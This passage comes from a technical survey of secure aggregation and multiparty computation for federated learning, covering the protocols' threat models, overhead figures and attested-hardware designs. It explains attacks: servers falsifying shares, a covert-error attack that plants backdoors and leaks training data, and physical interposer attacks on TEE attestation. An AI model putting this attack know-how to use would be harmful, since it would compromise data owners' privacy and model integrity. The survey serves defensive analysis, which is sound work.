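Two of Flamingo's designers later worked on the opposite problem, clients that sabotage the total. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) present a protocol in which each client proves that it has encrypted its update correctly and that the update is not too large. A malicious client can then affect the total only by choosing a false update within the permitted range. The protocol takes three round trips, while ACORN-robust, an earlier design with similar protection, takes more than ten with 1,000 clients. Armadillo also computes a sum up to seven times as fast as ACORN-robust.

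Armadillo, a newer design, assumes a semi-honest server, partly because of how it handles faulty shares. If a client sends a decryptor a share that doesn't match the client's commitment, the decryptor complains and reveals what it decrypted as evidence. A malicious server could use the decryptor as a decryption oracle by attaching a false commitment to an honest client's share, since the decryptor's complaint would expose the share.

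The other reason concerns the privacy proof, which needs a simulator that produces convincing messages without access to the clients' updates. A malicious server can wait to see the masked updates before deciding which clients count as present, so the simulator has to send its messages before the total they should match is determined. The usual solution is to treat one of the functions used to make the masks as perfectly random and let the simulator change its output afterward. If clients must also prove that they applied this function correctly, they commit to its output in advance, and the simulator can no longer change it.

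In the Armadillo paper, Ma and colleagues conclude that RoFL and ACORN-detect, two earlier designs that check clients' inputs, do not have the privacy against a malicious server that their designers claimed to have proved. This is a gap in the proofs, not in itself an attack. A commitment that the simulator can secretly reopen to a different value might close the gap. Until someone closes it, a protocol's protection against bad clients is not evidence that it also protects against a bad server.

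| Protocol | Server assumed in the privacy proof | Round trips per sum | What clients rely on besides the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, simpler version | Semi-honest | 4 | – |
| Bonawitz and colleagues, stronger version | Malicious | 5 | Key registry |
| SecAgg+, stronger version | Malicious | 6 | Key registry, or an honest server during key exchange |
| Flamingo | Malicious | 3 | Key registry and trusted random seed |
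| Armadillo | Semi-honest | 3 | Key registry and random choice of decryptors |

Armadillo can choose its decryptors with a random seed, as Flamingo does, or with a sampling protocol by Alon and colleagues that needs no trusted source of randomness.

### Measured overhead in a medical setting

None of these comparisons isolates the overhead of protecting against a malicious server. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) comes closer by measuring several variants of one system. Simulated hospitals trained a small network with about 60,000 parameters to tell normal from abnormal recordings of brain activity. The variants build on SecAgg+, so each client shares masks with only a few others, called its neighbors.

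The malicious variant adds signatures and acknowledgments, and it requires the server to commit to a single list of public keys. A client reveals its shares only after enough neighbors have acknowledged that it is present. Another option adds a notary, a separate party that helps clients check the total. The table gives the results for 40 clients, summed over 100 rounds and averaged over five runs.

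| Variant | Time for aggregation | Computing per client | Protocol traffic | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secure aggregation | 0.5 s | – | – | 10,269 s |
| Semi-honest | 25 s | 1.6 s | 1,005 MB | 15,984 s |
| Malicious | 48 s | 2.9 s | 1,096 MB | 16,102 s |
| Semi-honest with notary | 98 s | 3.9 s | 1,982 MB | 16,120 s |
| Malicious with notary | 121 s | 5.3 s | 2,073 MB | 16,570 s |

Protection against a malicious server nearly doubled aggregation time, but it added only 9% to the traffic and less than 1% to the total time. In a single run with 70 clients, it added 13% to the traffic and again less than 1% to the total time. By contrast, switching from no secure aggregation to the semi-honest variant lengthened training by 56%. Aggregation accounts for only 25 seconds of that increase, so most of it probably comes from handling the additional messages in the simulation.

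These figures are only a rough guide. All the clients ran on one computer, so the results leave out real network delays, which would make an extra exchange of messages take longer. Rajabi and Toorani did not simulate deliberate dropouts or a misbehaving server, so they never tested the checks against an attack. They measured less server computing time in the malicious variant (11.5 seconds) than in the semi-honest one (17.5 seconds), which they attribute to how the software recorded times.

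The malicious variant also does not cover the main attack in this section, because it assumes that everyone behaves honestly while clients create and register their keys. The server's commitment later prevents the server from showing different keys to different clients, but every check would still succeed if the list had contained invented clients from the start.

Rajabi and Toorani also set a low threshold, letting a bare majority of a client's neighbors, such as 6 out of 11, rebuild its secrets. With $n = 11$ neighbors and $t = 6$, the condition $2t > n + c$ holds only if no neighbor colludes with the server ($c = 0$). That is consistent with their threat model, which excludes malicious clients, but a deployment that had to tolerate some colluding hospitals would need a higher threshold and could then cope with fewer dropouts.

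### What the notary can check

The notary publishes random weights at the start of a round. Each client multiplies its parameters by these weights, adds up the results and sends the notary the sum as a tag. The notary adds the clients' tags. The clients then apply the same weights to the total the server announces and check that the result matches the sum of the tags. For example, with weights of 3 and 7, a correct total of (49, 20) gives 3 × 49 + 7 × 20 = 287. If the server announces (60, 20), the result is 320 and the clients reject it.

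This check nearly doubled the traffic, even though the tags are tiny. The increase is about 244 kB per client per round, almost exactly the size of the total that the server has to send to every client for checking. If the clients used that total to update the model themselves, the server would no longer need to send them the new model, so most of the extra traffic would replace existing traffic.

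The protection is limited because the server knows the weights before it announces the total. It could choose a false total that passes, such as (56, 17), which also gives 287. Rajabi and Toorani therefore describe the notary as a lightweight consistency check, not full protection against a server that adapts its answer. Clients also have to trust the notary not to work with the server, and the tags reveal a little about each update.

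The notary doesn't solve the problem of false dropout reports either, because it adds up the tags of only those clients the server lists as participants. If the server leaves a hospital out of both the list and the total, the total still matches the sum of the tags. Rajabi and Toorani suggest that the server could give each client a signed receipt for its update. The client would pass the receipt to the notary, which could then compile the list of participants itself.

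## Does splitting the work among several servers remove the assumption?

Splitting the work can weaken the assumption but doesn't remove it. Instead of trusting one particular server, clients have to trust that the servers won't all cheat together, and in many designs also that every server calculates correctly. Protection against a server that miscalculates can add a few percent to the running time or multiply it several times over, depending largely on whether the servers only add up updates or train the whole model.

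### What replaces trust in one server

Secret sharing protects clients only if the servers don't pool the pieces they hold. Clients would see nothing unusual if the servers did, and no cryptographic check can confirm that the organizations running them aren't colluding.

The number of honest servers a system needs depends on how the clients split their data. If all the pieces are needed to rebuild a value, one honest server keeps the value private. Cryptographers call this the dishonest-majority setting, because all the other servers may be corrupt. In the three-server design described earlier, the pieces overlap and any two servers can rebuild the value, so at least two must be honest. This stronger assumption, an honest majority, makes checking easier because the servers can compare copies.

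Finding independent operators can be difficult. Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, describe a system in which cars jointly learn to recognize traffic signs. They suggest that a carmaker, a mobility supplier and an independent company could run the three servers, but a carmaker may not be independent of its own supplier.

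The clients can also run the servers themselves. In *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), the clients randomly elect a committee large enough that a majority of its members are almost certainly honest. The committee combines the updates with a protocol that withstands malicious members. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, this took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. The guarantee fails if one organization can register many clients, as in the attacks with invented clients.

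### Calculating with shares

Servers can add shared numbers without exchanging any messages, because each simply adds its own pieces. Multiplying two shared numbers takes more work. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, explain the standard method, which uses random numbers prepared in advance. The servers hold shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c$. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal only the differences $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, and then use

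$$xy = c + d \cdot b + e \cdot a + d \cdot e$$

Suppose $x = 12$ and $y = 7$, and the prepared numbers are 5, 9 and 45. The servers reveal the differences 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 − 9 = −2, but no one can work out $x$ and $y$ from these without knowing 5 and 9. The formula gives 45 + 63 − 10 − 14 = 84, the correct product. Each server evaluates the formula on its own pieces, so the product also stays split among the servers.

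Comparisons take still more messages. If one server holds the piece 85 and the other holds 27, the number is 12, again modulo 100. If the other holds 5, the number is 90, which stands for −10. The first server holds 85 in both cases, so it can't determine on its own whether the number is positive. Neural networks make this comparison constantly, because many neurons pass on only positive results.

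### Changing a number without reading it

A single server can change a shared number by changing its own piece. In the earlier secret-sharing example, the servers' subtotals are 90 and 59, which add up to 49 modulo 100. If the first server adds 11 to its subtotal and reports 1, the total becomes 60. It can do this without access to the true total or the other subtotal.

For a simple sum, a false value from one server spoils the result but reveals nothing about the clients' numbers. In training, the servers also multiply and compare, and a false value in one step affects later steps. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that adds chosen errors to the results of multiplications, which nearly all protocols designed for semi-honest servers allow.

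The cheating server in their experiments could not see the training data or the model. It could still plant a backdoor in simple models, so that a certain input feature triggered a wrong answer almost every time. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.3% in these models and at most 4% in small neural networks, which the data owners might not notice.

The errors could also make the finished model reveal more about its training data. Jagielski and colleagues measured what share of the training records an attacker could identify while mistaking only one in a thousand other records for training records. For a simple model trained on Texas, a standard dataset of hospital stays, the errors raised that share from 3% to 76%. In another test, they recovered images of clothing from the finished model with an average error of 1.7–3.6% of the brightness range. That attack ruined the model, so the owners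 would certainly notice it, though perhaps only after the attacker had the images.

These were simulations on unprotected data with small models, but they weaken the argument that a company will stay honest to protect its reputation. A company that can cheat without visibly harming the model has little reason to fear discovery. The simulations also show that a protocol that doesn't guarantee correct training can also fail to protect privacy.

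### Authentication tags on shares

Servers can detect such changes with authentication tags. The tag for a number $x$ is $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is a secret key. Each of the two servers holds a piece of the key, so neither knows it. The method below follows *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025), but uses small numbers and arithmetic modulo 101, a prime, to keep the check simple.

Let the key be 37, of which server 1 holds 25 and server 2 holds 12. Each client's number and its tag are split between the servers.

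| | Number | Tag | Server 1's pieces (number, tag) | Server 2's pieces (number, tag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 | 85, 10 | 28, 30 |
| B | 30 | 100 | 44, 72 | 87, 28 |
| C | 7 | 57 | 61, 90 | 47, 68 |
| Total | 49 | 96 | 89, 71 | 61, 25 |

Adding the tags gives the tag of the total, because $37 \times 12 + 37 \times 30 + 37 \times 7 = 37 \times 49$. The servers can therefore check the total without putting the key together.

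1. They reveal their pieces of the total, 89 and 61, which add up to 49.
2. Each multiplies its piece of the key by 49 and subtracts the result from its piece of the tag. Server 1 gets 71 − 25 × 49, or 58. Server 2 gets 25 − 12 × 49, or 43.
3. Each commits to its answer before seeing the other's. They then reveal the answers and add them. The sum is 101, or 0 modulo 101, so the total passes.

Suppose server 1 reveals 100 instead of 89, which changes the total to 60. In the second step, server 2 gets 25 − 12 × 60, or 12. The sum must be 0, so server 1 has to answer 89, but its own calculation gives 86. The missing 3 is 37 × 11, the key times the error, and server 1 can't work it out because it holds only 25 of the key. It has to guess, with a one in 101 chance of being right, and a far smaller chance in real systems, which use far larger numbers. Without the commitments, server 1 could wait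 for server 2's answer and choose 89 to match.

The servers can also check thousands of numbers at once by combining them with random weights, which keeps the check short for a sum over a large model.

Jiang and colleagues don't let the servers create the tags alone, because a malicious server might tag a different number from the one it received. In their faster version, the client learns both pieces of the key and makes the tags itself. A client that colluded with a server could give that server the whole key, so they also offer a slower version that withstands such collusion.

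Tags also have to cover the data from the moment the client sends it. In *Outsourcing Private Machine Learning via Lightweight Secure Arithmetic Computation*, Garg, Ghodsi and colleagues (2018) point out that a server can change its piece of a client's input before the protected calculation begins. Even a protocol that is secure against malicious servers will then compute on the wrong number. In their remedy, the client sends a tag with its input, and the servers check the tag during the calculation.

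### The price for sums

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the lowest overheads for protection against a malicious server. Two servers check that no client has sent an extremely large update, then add the updates together. Keeping updates private when one server is malicious added 7–25% to the running time and almost nothing to the traffic, compared with assuming semi-honest servers.

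The overhead is low because ELSA checks only the steps where privacy requires it, when the servers examine each client's update. It leaves the final addition unchecked because a false subtotal can't reveal anybody's update. The client supplies the random numbers for the checked steps, so it can work out in advance which messages the servers should exchange. It sends the servers a fingerprint of those messages, and an honest server stops if the actual ones don't match.

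AlphaFL adds a guarantee that the total is correct. Jiang and colleagues found that the version in which clients and servers don't collude took 25–79% longer to run than ELSA but used slightly less traffic.

The overhead was higher in Clover, the three-server system described in *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*. Compared with the semi-honest version, traffic between the servers rose to about 2.67 times as much, and their running time to as much as 3.67 times. Traffic between clients and servers hardly changed. Clover's servers do more than add, because each client sends only the largest entries of its update and the servers have to put them in the right positions without learning which positions those are. They do this by shuffling shared lists, and each shuffle needs a check.

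Clover's servers also add noise for differential privacy. A malicious server could choose its noise to distort the model, so the other servers test statistically whether the noise has the expected distribution. The test limits the distortion but doesn't rule it out.

Yuca and colleagues compared several protocols on the same task, averaging updates with 1.68 million parameters from two clients. Three servers ran on a fast local network.

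| Corrupt servers tolerated | Who prepares the shares | Semi-honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Servers | 1,149 s | 1,522 s |
| Two of three | Servers | 1,370 s | 6,234 s |
| One of three | Clients | 20.5 s | – |
| Two of three | Clients | 25.5 s | – |

Malicious security takes 1.3 times as long as semi-honest security in the first row and 4.6 times as long in the second. Yuca and colleagues also found that the semi-honest protocols run much faster when the clients split their own updates. Compared with that faster version, malicious security takes 74 times as long if one server may be corrupt and 244 times as long if two may be. All four ratios come from the same experiment, so a ratio is hard to interpret unless its baseline is given.

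Part of the larger gap may be due to MP-SPDZ, the software that Yuca and colleagues used. They added client-made shares only for semi-honest servers, because the malicious protocols also need tags. Jiang and colleagues let clients make the tags too, and in the version without collusion this was three times as fast as the method in MP-SPDZ.

*TAPAS* divides the work unevenly. One server handles the long vectors, while the other mainly stores and adds short secret seeds from which the masks can be calculated. The paper reports that its design runs 93 times as fast as Prio, an earlier design, and 17.5 times as fast as ELSA for updates with about 262,000 entries. These comparisons don't isolate the overhead of protecting against malicious servers, but the paper's formulas show part of it. In one version, this protection makes the second server's computing time grow with the size of the model,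 which partly defeats the purpose of giving that server less work. A version based on lattice cryptography avoids this growth.

### The price for training a whole model

When the servers train the model themselves, clients can send shares of their data once and leave. In *Adam in Private*, Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues (2021) measured training time with three servers, at most one of them corrupt. The table shows the time for one pass through the training data. One pass was enough for the small network, which recognizes handwritten digits, but AlexNet and VGG16, which are larger image classifiers, need several.

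| Network | Connection | Semi-honest | Malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Local | 117 s | 570 s | 4.9 |
| Small network | Long-distance | 1.3 h | 3.2 h | 2.5 |
| AlexNet | Local | 0.9 h | 4.2 h | 4.8 |
| AlexNet | Long-distance | 13.8 h | 44.4 h | 3.2 |
| VGG16 | Local | 12.0 h | 44.9 h | 3.7 |
| VGG16 | Long-distance | 96.6 h | 359.2 h | 3.7 |

The checks didn't reduce accuracy on the digits, which was 95.6% in both cases. One ordinary computer needed 17.7 seconds to train a comparable network without protection. Attrapadung and colleagues estimated that training VGG16 to 75% accuracy over a long-distance connection would take 580 hours assuming semi-honest servers and 2,155 hours, or about three months, allowing for malicious ones.

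The figures for malicious servers use a fairly weak check. A cheating server has just under a 1% chance of escaping it, while many systems aim for less than one in a trillion. Attrapadung and colleagues argue that this is enough because a server gets only one chance to cheat. A stricter check would probably take longer.

### Why the ratios differ so much

The main reason is the amount of work that needs checking. Servers can add shared numbers on their own, and one test at the end can cover the whole sum. Training involves a huge number of multiplications and comparisons, and a server could introduce an error in any of them. In protocols that use tags, each multiplication or comparison also uses up prepared random numbers that need tags of their own.

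The overhead also depends on how many servers may be corrupt. With an honest majority, servers can use duplicate pieces to check each other. If all but one may be corrupt, the honest server has no reliable server to compare with and must rely on tags. In the test by Yuca and colleagues, preparation for this setting took 286 GB of traffic, compared with 31 GB for the semi-honest version. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) puts the general gap between this setting and weaker ones at about a factor of ten.

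The network also changes the ratio. Pentyala and colleagues estimate running time as

$$T \approx T_{\text{comp}} + R \cdot \tau + \frac{S}{BW}$$

where $T_{\text{comp}}$ is computing time, $R$ is the number of rounds of messages, $\tau$ is the delay per round, $S$ is the amount of data and $BW$ is the speed of the connection. Security checks add computing and data but may need few extra rounds. When both versions spend most of their time waiting for messages, the ratio shrinks. This would explain why it fell from 4.9 to 2.5 for the small network on a long-distance connection. For VGG16, which exchanges far more data, it stayed at 3.7.

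A low ratio can therefore result from a slow baseline. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) provides an example from a related task, checking whether small changes to an input could alter a network's answer. With general-purpose software, malicious security increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds, a ratio of 3.2, and the traffic by a factor of 8.7. A specialized semi-honest program did the same job in 4.3 seconds, so a user who switched from it to the general-purpose software for malicious security would wait 136 times as long.

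### Private but possibly wrong

A protocol described as secure against a malicious server may guarantee only privacy. Rathee and colleagues acknowledge that if one of ELSA's servers is malicious, honest clients' updates stay private, but the total and the check for oversized updates are unreliable. Privacy also requires a minimum number of updates in each total, which the honest server enforces so that the malicious one can't isolate a client.

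The same distinction helps explain a disagreement about Prio. Rathee and colleagues list it as private against a malicious server, while *TAPAS* and *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) list it as designed for semi-honest servers. The Internet draft by Barnes and colleagues, which specifies a version of Prio, states that privacy requires at least one honest server, which supports the first rating. But Prio's checks are meant to catch clients that send invalid numbers. They don't stop a corrupt server from adding 11 to its subtotal, so the second rating fits if it refers to the correctness of the result.

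Prio+, a faster successor to Prio, gives weaker protection against a malicious server. Clients send their numbers as secret-shared bits, and the servers convert these into shares they can add. Rathee and colleagues explain that a malicious server can introduce errors during this conversion, and that the effect of these errors depends on the secret number, so even privacy is not guaranteed.

| System | Inputs stay private if | The result is reliable if |
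|---|---|---|
| Prio | One server is honest | All servers follow the protocol |
| ELSA | One server is honest | Both servers follow the protocol |
| AlphaFL | One server is honest | One server is honest, but the protocol may halt |
| Clover | At most one of three servers is corrupt | At most one of three is corrupt, but the protocol may halt |
| TAPAS, malicious version | One server is honest | One server is honest, but the protocol may halt and identify the cheater |
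| Mario | Too few servers are corrupt to decrypt | Fewer than half are malicious |
| PRoVeFL | One server is honest | One server is honest |

TAPAS identifies the cheater, which makes it harder to sabotage training without consequences. In ELSA, the honest server can't tell whether a check failed because a client cheated or because the other server lied. TAPAS has the parties sign their messages before the servers combine anything, so the signatures show who deviated.

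*Mario*, by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, goes further and aims to deliver the correct result even when some servers cheat. Clients encrypt their updates with homomorphic encryption, one server adds the ciphertexts, and a group of servers jointly decrypts the total. Before decrypting, the other servers check that the ciphertext is the sum of what the clients sent. This check prevents the adding server from submitting a single client's update for decryption, which is the danger in HE-OFT. Clients accept the result that a majority of servers support.

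Mario can keep inputs private with all but one server malicious, but it guarantees a correct result only if fewer than half are. Both guarantees depend on the threshold, which is the number of servers needed to decrypt. With five servers and a threshold of four, three corrupt servers can't decrypt anything, but two that refuse to help can block the result. With a threshold of three, two corrupt servers can't block it, but three could read every update. Nguyen and colleagues found Mario to be 3.4 times as fast as ELSA and 283 times as fast as Prio+.

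PRoVeFL is designed to verify more complicated ways of combining updates, such as discarding the most extreme values. Its servers do part of this work on decrypted numbers, which the clients have first multiplied, under encryption, by a secret random number. Multiplying 12 and 30 by 7, for example, gives 84 and 210. The order stays the same, so the filter still works, but the ratio also stays the same, so the servers seem to learn more than which number is larger. Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVeFL runs up to 100 times as fast as Prio and 10 times as fast as ELSA.

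Garg and colleagues describe a protocol for making predictions with a finished model. Its guarantee is the reverse of ELSA's. If both servers are corrupt, they can read the inputs, but they can't give a wrong answer without the clients noticing, because they have to attach a proof. Garg and colleagues tested only the basic protocol, without this proof.

### Two servers that check each other

In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026), one server adds the updates, while a second helps remove the masks and supplies the information for checking the total. Clients check the total with tags made from weighted sums, as in Rajabi and Toorani's notary scheme.

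Unlike the server in that scheme, the server that does the adding knows neither the weights nor the unmasked total, so it would have to guess a false total that passes the check. For updates with 20,000 parameters, a client needed 18 milliseconds to prepare its contribution and 9.5 milliseconds to check the result. The tag stays the same size however large the model is.

Neither server can choose a harmful starting model alone, because each sends the clients a random seed and the clients generate the first model from both seeds. If training starts from a pretrained model, Zhou expects clients to download it from a trusted public source.

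The scheme assumes that the servers don't collude and that clients follow the protocol. A server working with a client could pass off a forged contribution as that client's genuine update, and Zhou's guarantee doesn't cover such forgeries. This is a reasonable choice for a few banks or hospitals but a weak basis for a public service, whose operator could register as a client.

### The trusted dealer

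In many systems, a dealer prepares the random numbers used for multiplication in advance and distributes pieces of them among the servers. The clients must trust the dealer too, which is easy to overlook because the dealer never sees any data and may finish before the clients send their inputs.

In the earlier multiplication, the servers revealed the difference 7. The dealer knows that the random number was 5, so if it colludes with either server, it can add the two and recover the secret number, 12. This works for every number the servers multiply. The dealer can also spoil the result without colluding, because if it hands out pieces of 46 instead of 45, the servers will calculate 85 instead of 84. A two-server system with a dealer therefore depends on three parties, and the honest-server assumption applies to the dealer as much as it did to the single server.

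Published times may also leave out the dealer's work. Pentyala and colleagues won a 2026 competition with a system that predicts how strongly a secret drug candidate binds to a protein, in under 10 milliseconds per prediction. The competition measured only the time after the servers had received their pieces of the input, and didn't count the dealer's preparation. The system relies on a trusted dealer and semi-honest servers.

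The servers can generate the random numbers themselves, but this is often the part of the protocol that takes the most time and communication. In the slowest test by Yuca and colleagues, the work done in advance, including supplying the inputs, took 53 of the 104 minutes and accounted for nearly all the traffic. The servers can do some of this work when they would otherwise be idle, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

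ELSA lets the clients act as dealers without requiring the servers to trust them. Each client prepares the random numbers for the checks on its own update, so it learns nothing about anyone else from them. A client might supply false numbers to get an oversized update past the check, so the servers test the numbers first, partly by using up one set to verify another. This is much faster than having the servers generate the numbers, though clients must send more data.

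A trusted helper can also provide guarantees that the servers couldn't achieve alone, but the helper must follow the protocol even when the servers don't. In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025), a semi-honest third party identifies malicious servers and reveals their pieces to the others, so the calculation can continue without them. This works with up to $n - 2$ malicious servers out of $n$. If all but one were malicious, revealing their pieces would let the last server read the clients' inputs, so the protocol halts instead.

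## Can attested hardware take the place of an honest server?

Attested hardware lets clients check which program a server will run on their data and stops the operator from secretly swapping in another. It protects them much less against an operator who tampers with the machine itself. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that such tampering takes only brief access to the machine and parts costing less than $1,000.

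### Isolated memory, measurement and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. Intel's SGX shields a single program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so an administrator who inspects it sees only ciphertext.

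When a TEE starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs it with a secret key certified by the manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation. A client compares the fingerprint with that of a program it trusts, and sends its data only if they match. The attestation can also cover an encryption key that the program generated, so the client knows that only this program can decrypt the data.

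*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes CalTrain, an early training system of this kind that used SGX. Participants checked the enclave's attestation before giving the enclave the keys to their encrypted training data. SGX offered only 128 MB of protected memory at the time, so the enclave ran the first layers of the network and the rest ran in the unprotected part of the machine.

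### Training on plain data inside the hardware

Google now trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, entirely on attested servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates.

1. **Publication.** Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it.
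2. **Checks.** A phone receives the policy and an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in TEEs. It checks that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software.
3. **Upload.** The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. Its work is then done.
4. **Decryption.** The key service checks the attestation of the main training TEE and gives it the decryption keys only if its software matches the policy.
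5. **Training.** In each round, the main TEE selects some of the uploads and divides the work among other TEEs, whose attestation it has checked. The program combines the resulting updates, adds noise for differential privacy and changes the model.
6. **Release.** The operator receives only the noisy models that the program releases.

Steps 1 to 4 happen before training, and the program then repeats step 5 for thousands of rounds. If the hardware works as intended, this arrangement blocks many of the deviations described in earlier sections.

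| What the operator tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changing the sum or counting a client twice | Blocked, because the attested program does the adding |
| Having a single client's data decrypted | Blocked, because only approved programs get the keys |
| Sending one client a special model | Not possible, because clients don't train |
| Surrounding one client with invented ones | Possible, but the program still adds all the noise |
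| Repeating a round to average out the noise | Blocked, because the key service tracks what the program has released |
| Withholding uploads or shutting down | Possible |
| Publishing a program that leaks data | Possible, but visible in the log |

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which describes the architecture behind Google's system, requires the privacy guarantee to hold even if every other participant is fake. Fake clients therefore do less harm in this design than in secure aggregation with shared noise.

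The protection against repeated rounds has to let a program restart after a crash. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. If it restarted from an earlier state, it would release the model from round 200 again with different noise, and the operator could compare the two versions.

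### A harmful program with a valid attestation

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is any good. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, makes the same distinction. If Google published a program that added a tenth of the promised noise, its fingerprint would be correct and phones would accept it, because they check that the policy is in the log, not that anyone has reviewed it. Outsiders could discover the problem by reading the program, but perhaps only after it had processed the data. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, but the production system they describe did not yet do so.

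The operator can also see from outside a TEE which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, and it may learn something from message sizes or the timing of operations. Eichner and colleagues leave such indirect leaks out of their threat model.

Attestation can also fail to secure the client's connection to the server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption of internet connections. The researchers found that a client can verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data for a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Google's training system relies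 less on the connection, because phones encrypt their data with a key that the attested key service has signed.

### What the operators publish

Google's log contains every program that may process the uploads, so outsiders can inspect these programs without owning a participating phone. Google also publishes the source code of the software that runs them, and anyone can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. With the earlier system, a determined phone owner could examine the software on the phone but could not verify what the server did.

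Some of the code is not public, because Google can load settings and its own data-processing code while a program runs. Eichner and colleagues argue that differential privacy holds whatever this code does, as long as it handles one person's data at a time and keeps nothing for the next. The published program has to enforce both conditions. Phones are also harder to verify than servers, because their apps may contain proprietary code.

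Daly and colleagues compare the new system with Google's earlier federated learning system. For a Japanese language model, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed during 38 days of training under the old system. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, with about a third of the privacy loss and no significant change in typing speed. The largest models so far have 10 million parameters. These results don't show how much overhead the hardware adds, because nobody trained the same models on unprotected servers.

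Google uses the same architecture for statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system for studying how people use generative AI, and *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Google Research) describes one for finding new words typed in Gboard.

Meta's Papaya, an earlier federated learning system, used SGX to add up updates, but Eichner and colleagues note that outsiders couldn't verify it. Meta's later *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which computes statistics, makes the code and its fingerprint available for audit before clients send anything. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated learning system for agriculture, likewise compares each server's attestation with the fingerprint of open-source software. Its designers chose TEEs because splitting the calculation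 among several servers would take too much computing.

### Running homomorphic encryption inside the hardware

All these systems depend on the hardware both to keep data secret and to run the right program. A client can instead encrypt its data homomorphically and rely on the hardware only for correctness. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) presents Argos, a system built this way.

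In Argos, a small supervising program isolates the encrypted computation from the rest of the machine. It keeps a running fingerprint of the computation's code, its inputs and the messages exchanged, which a separate security chip signs at the end. The client checks the signature before decrypting, so the server can't trick the client into decrypting a malformed ciphertext or the result of a different calculation. Since the data is always encrypted, the client doesn't need an attestation before sending it, and one signature per computation is enough.

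In Argos, the main processor and its memory hold no secrets. This protects Argos from a large family of attacks in which other software on the same machine infers secrets from the processor's behavior. Such attacks have repeatedly exposed data and attestation keys in ordinary TEEs. Argos also runs on most processors made since 2008.

In the 2024 tests, Argos added an average of 3% to the time for homomorphic computation. The overhead was below 8% for the more complicated tasks of looking up a database entry without revealing which one and finding the entries that two private lists have in common. Argos was also 80 times as fast as earlier work that ran homomorphic encryption in SGX. Drean and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 to 1 million times, although newer systems such as Laminate have far less overhead for some computations. If the 3% applied to HE-OFT, its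 shortest query would take about 13 seconds longer.

Argos's 3% overhead comes on top of the cost of homomorphic encryption, which Drean and colleagues describe as 1,000 to 10 million times slower than computing on plain data. A calculation that takes one second on plain data would take at least 1,000 seconds under encryption, and Argos would raise that minimum to about 1,030. Training whole models is therefore more practical on plain data, while Argos suits systems that already use homomorphic encryption. As with proofs, clients that share CKKS results would still have to add noise.

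The two designs fail differently.

| If an attacker defeats the hardware | Plain data in a TEE | Homomorphic encryption in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| By reading memory | Training data is exposed | Only ciphertexts are exposed |
| By forging an attestation | Clients may send data to an unprotected machine | Clients may decrypt wrong ciphertexts |
| What protects clients then | Nothing, unless they protected the data in another way | Encryption, as long as the server follows the rules |

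If the attested hardware fails, training with homomorphic encryption again depends on the server being honest. When the hardware processes plain data, a failure can expose the training examples themselves, which never left the phone in Google's earlier system.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024) also uses hardware only for correctness, but without homomorphic encryption. It attests each step of federated learning and links the attestations into a record of the whole training process, mainly to catch data providers that break the rules.

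### Physical attacks on attestation

Attestation no longer has the record of mostly resisting practical attacks that Viand and colleagues described in 2023. Several recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that one attack, Battering RAM, lets a cloud provider or an insider with limited physical access compromise attestation and plant hidden backdoors. Keysight (2025) describes another, WireTap, which extracts an SGX signing key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), first disclosed in October 2025, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) each describe a wider-ranging attack than these two.

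| Attack | Access needed | What it compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access | Protected memory on Intel processors, and attestation on AMD's |
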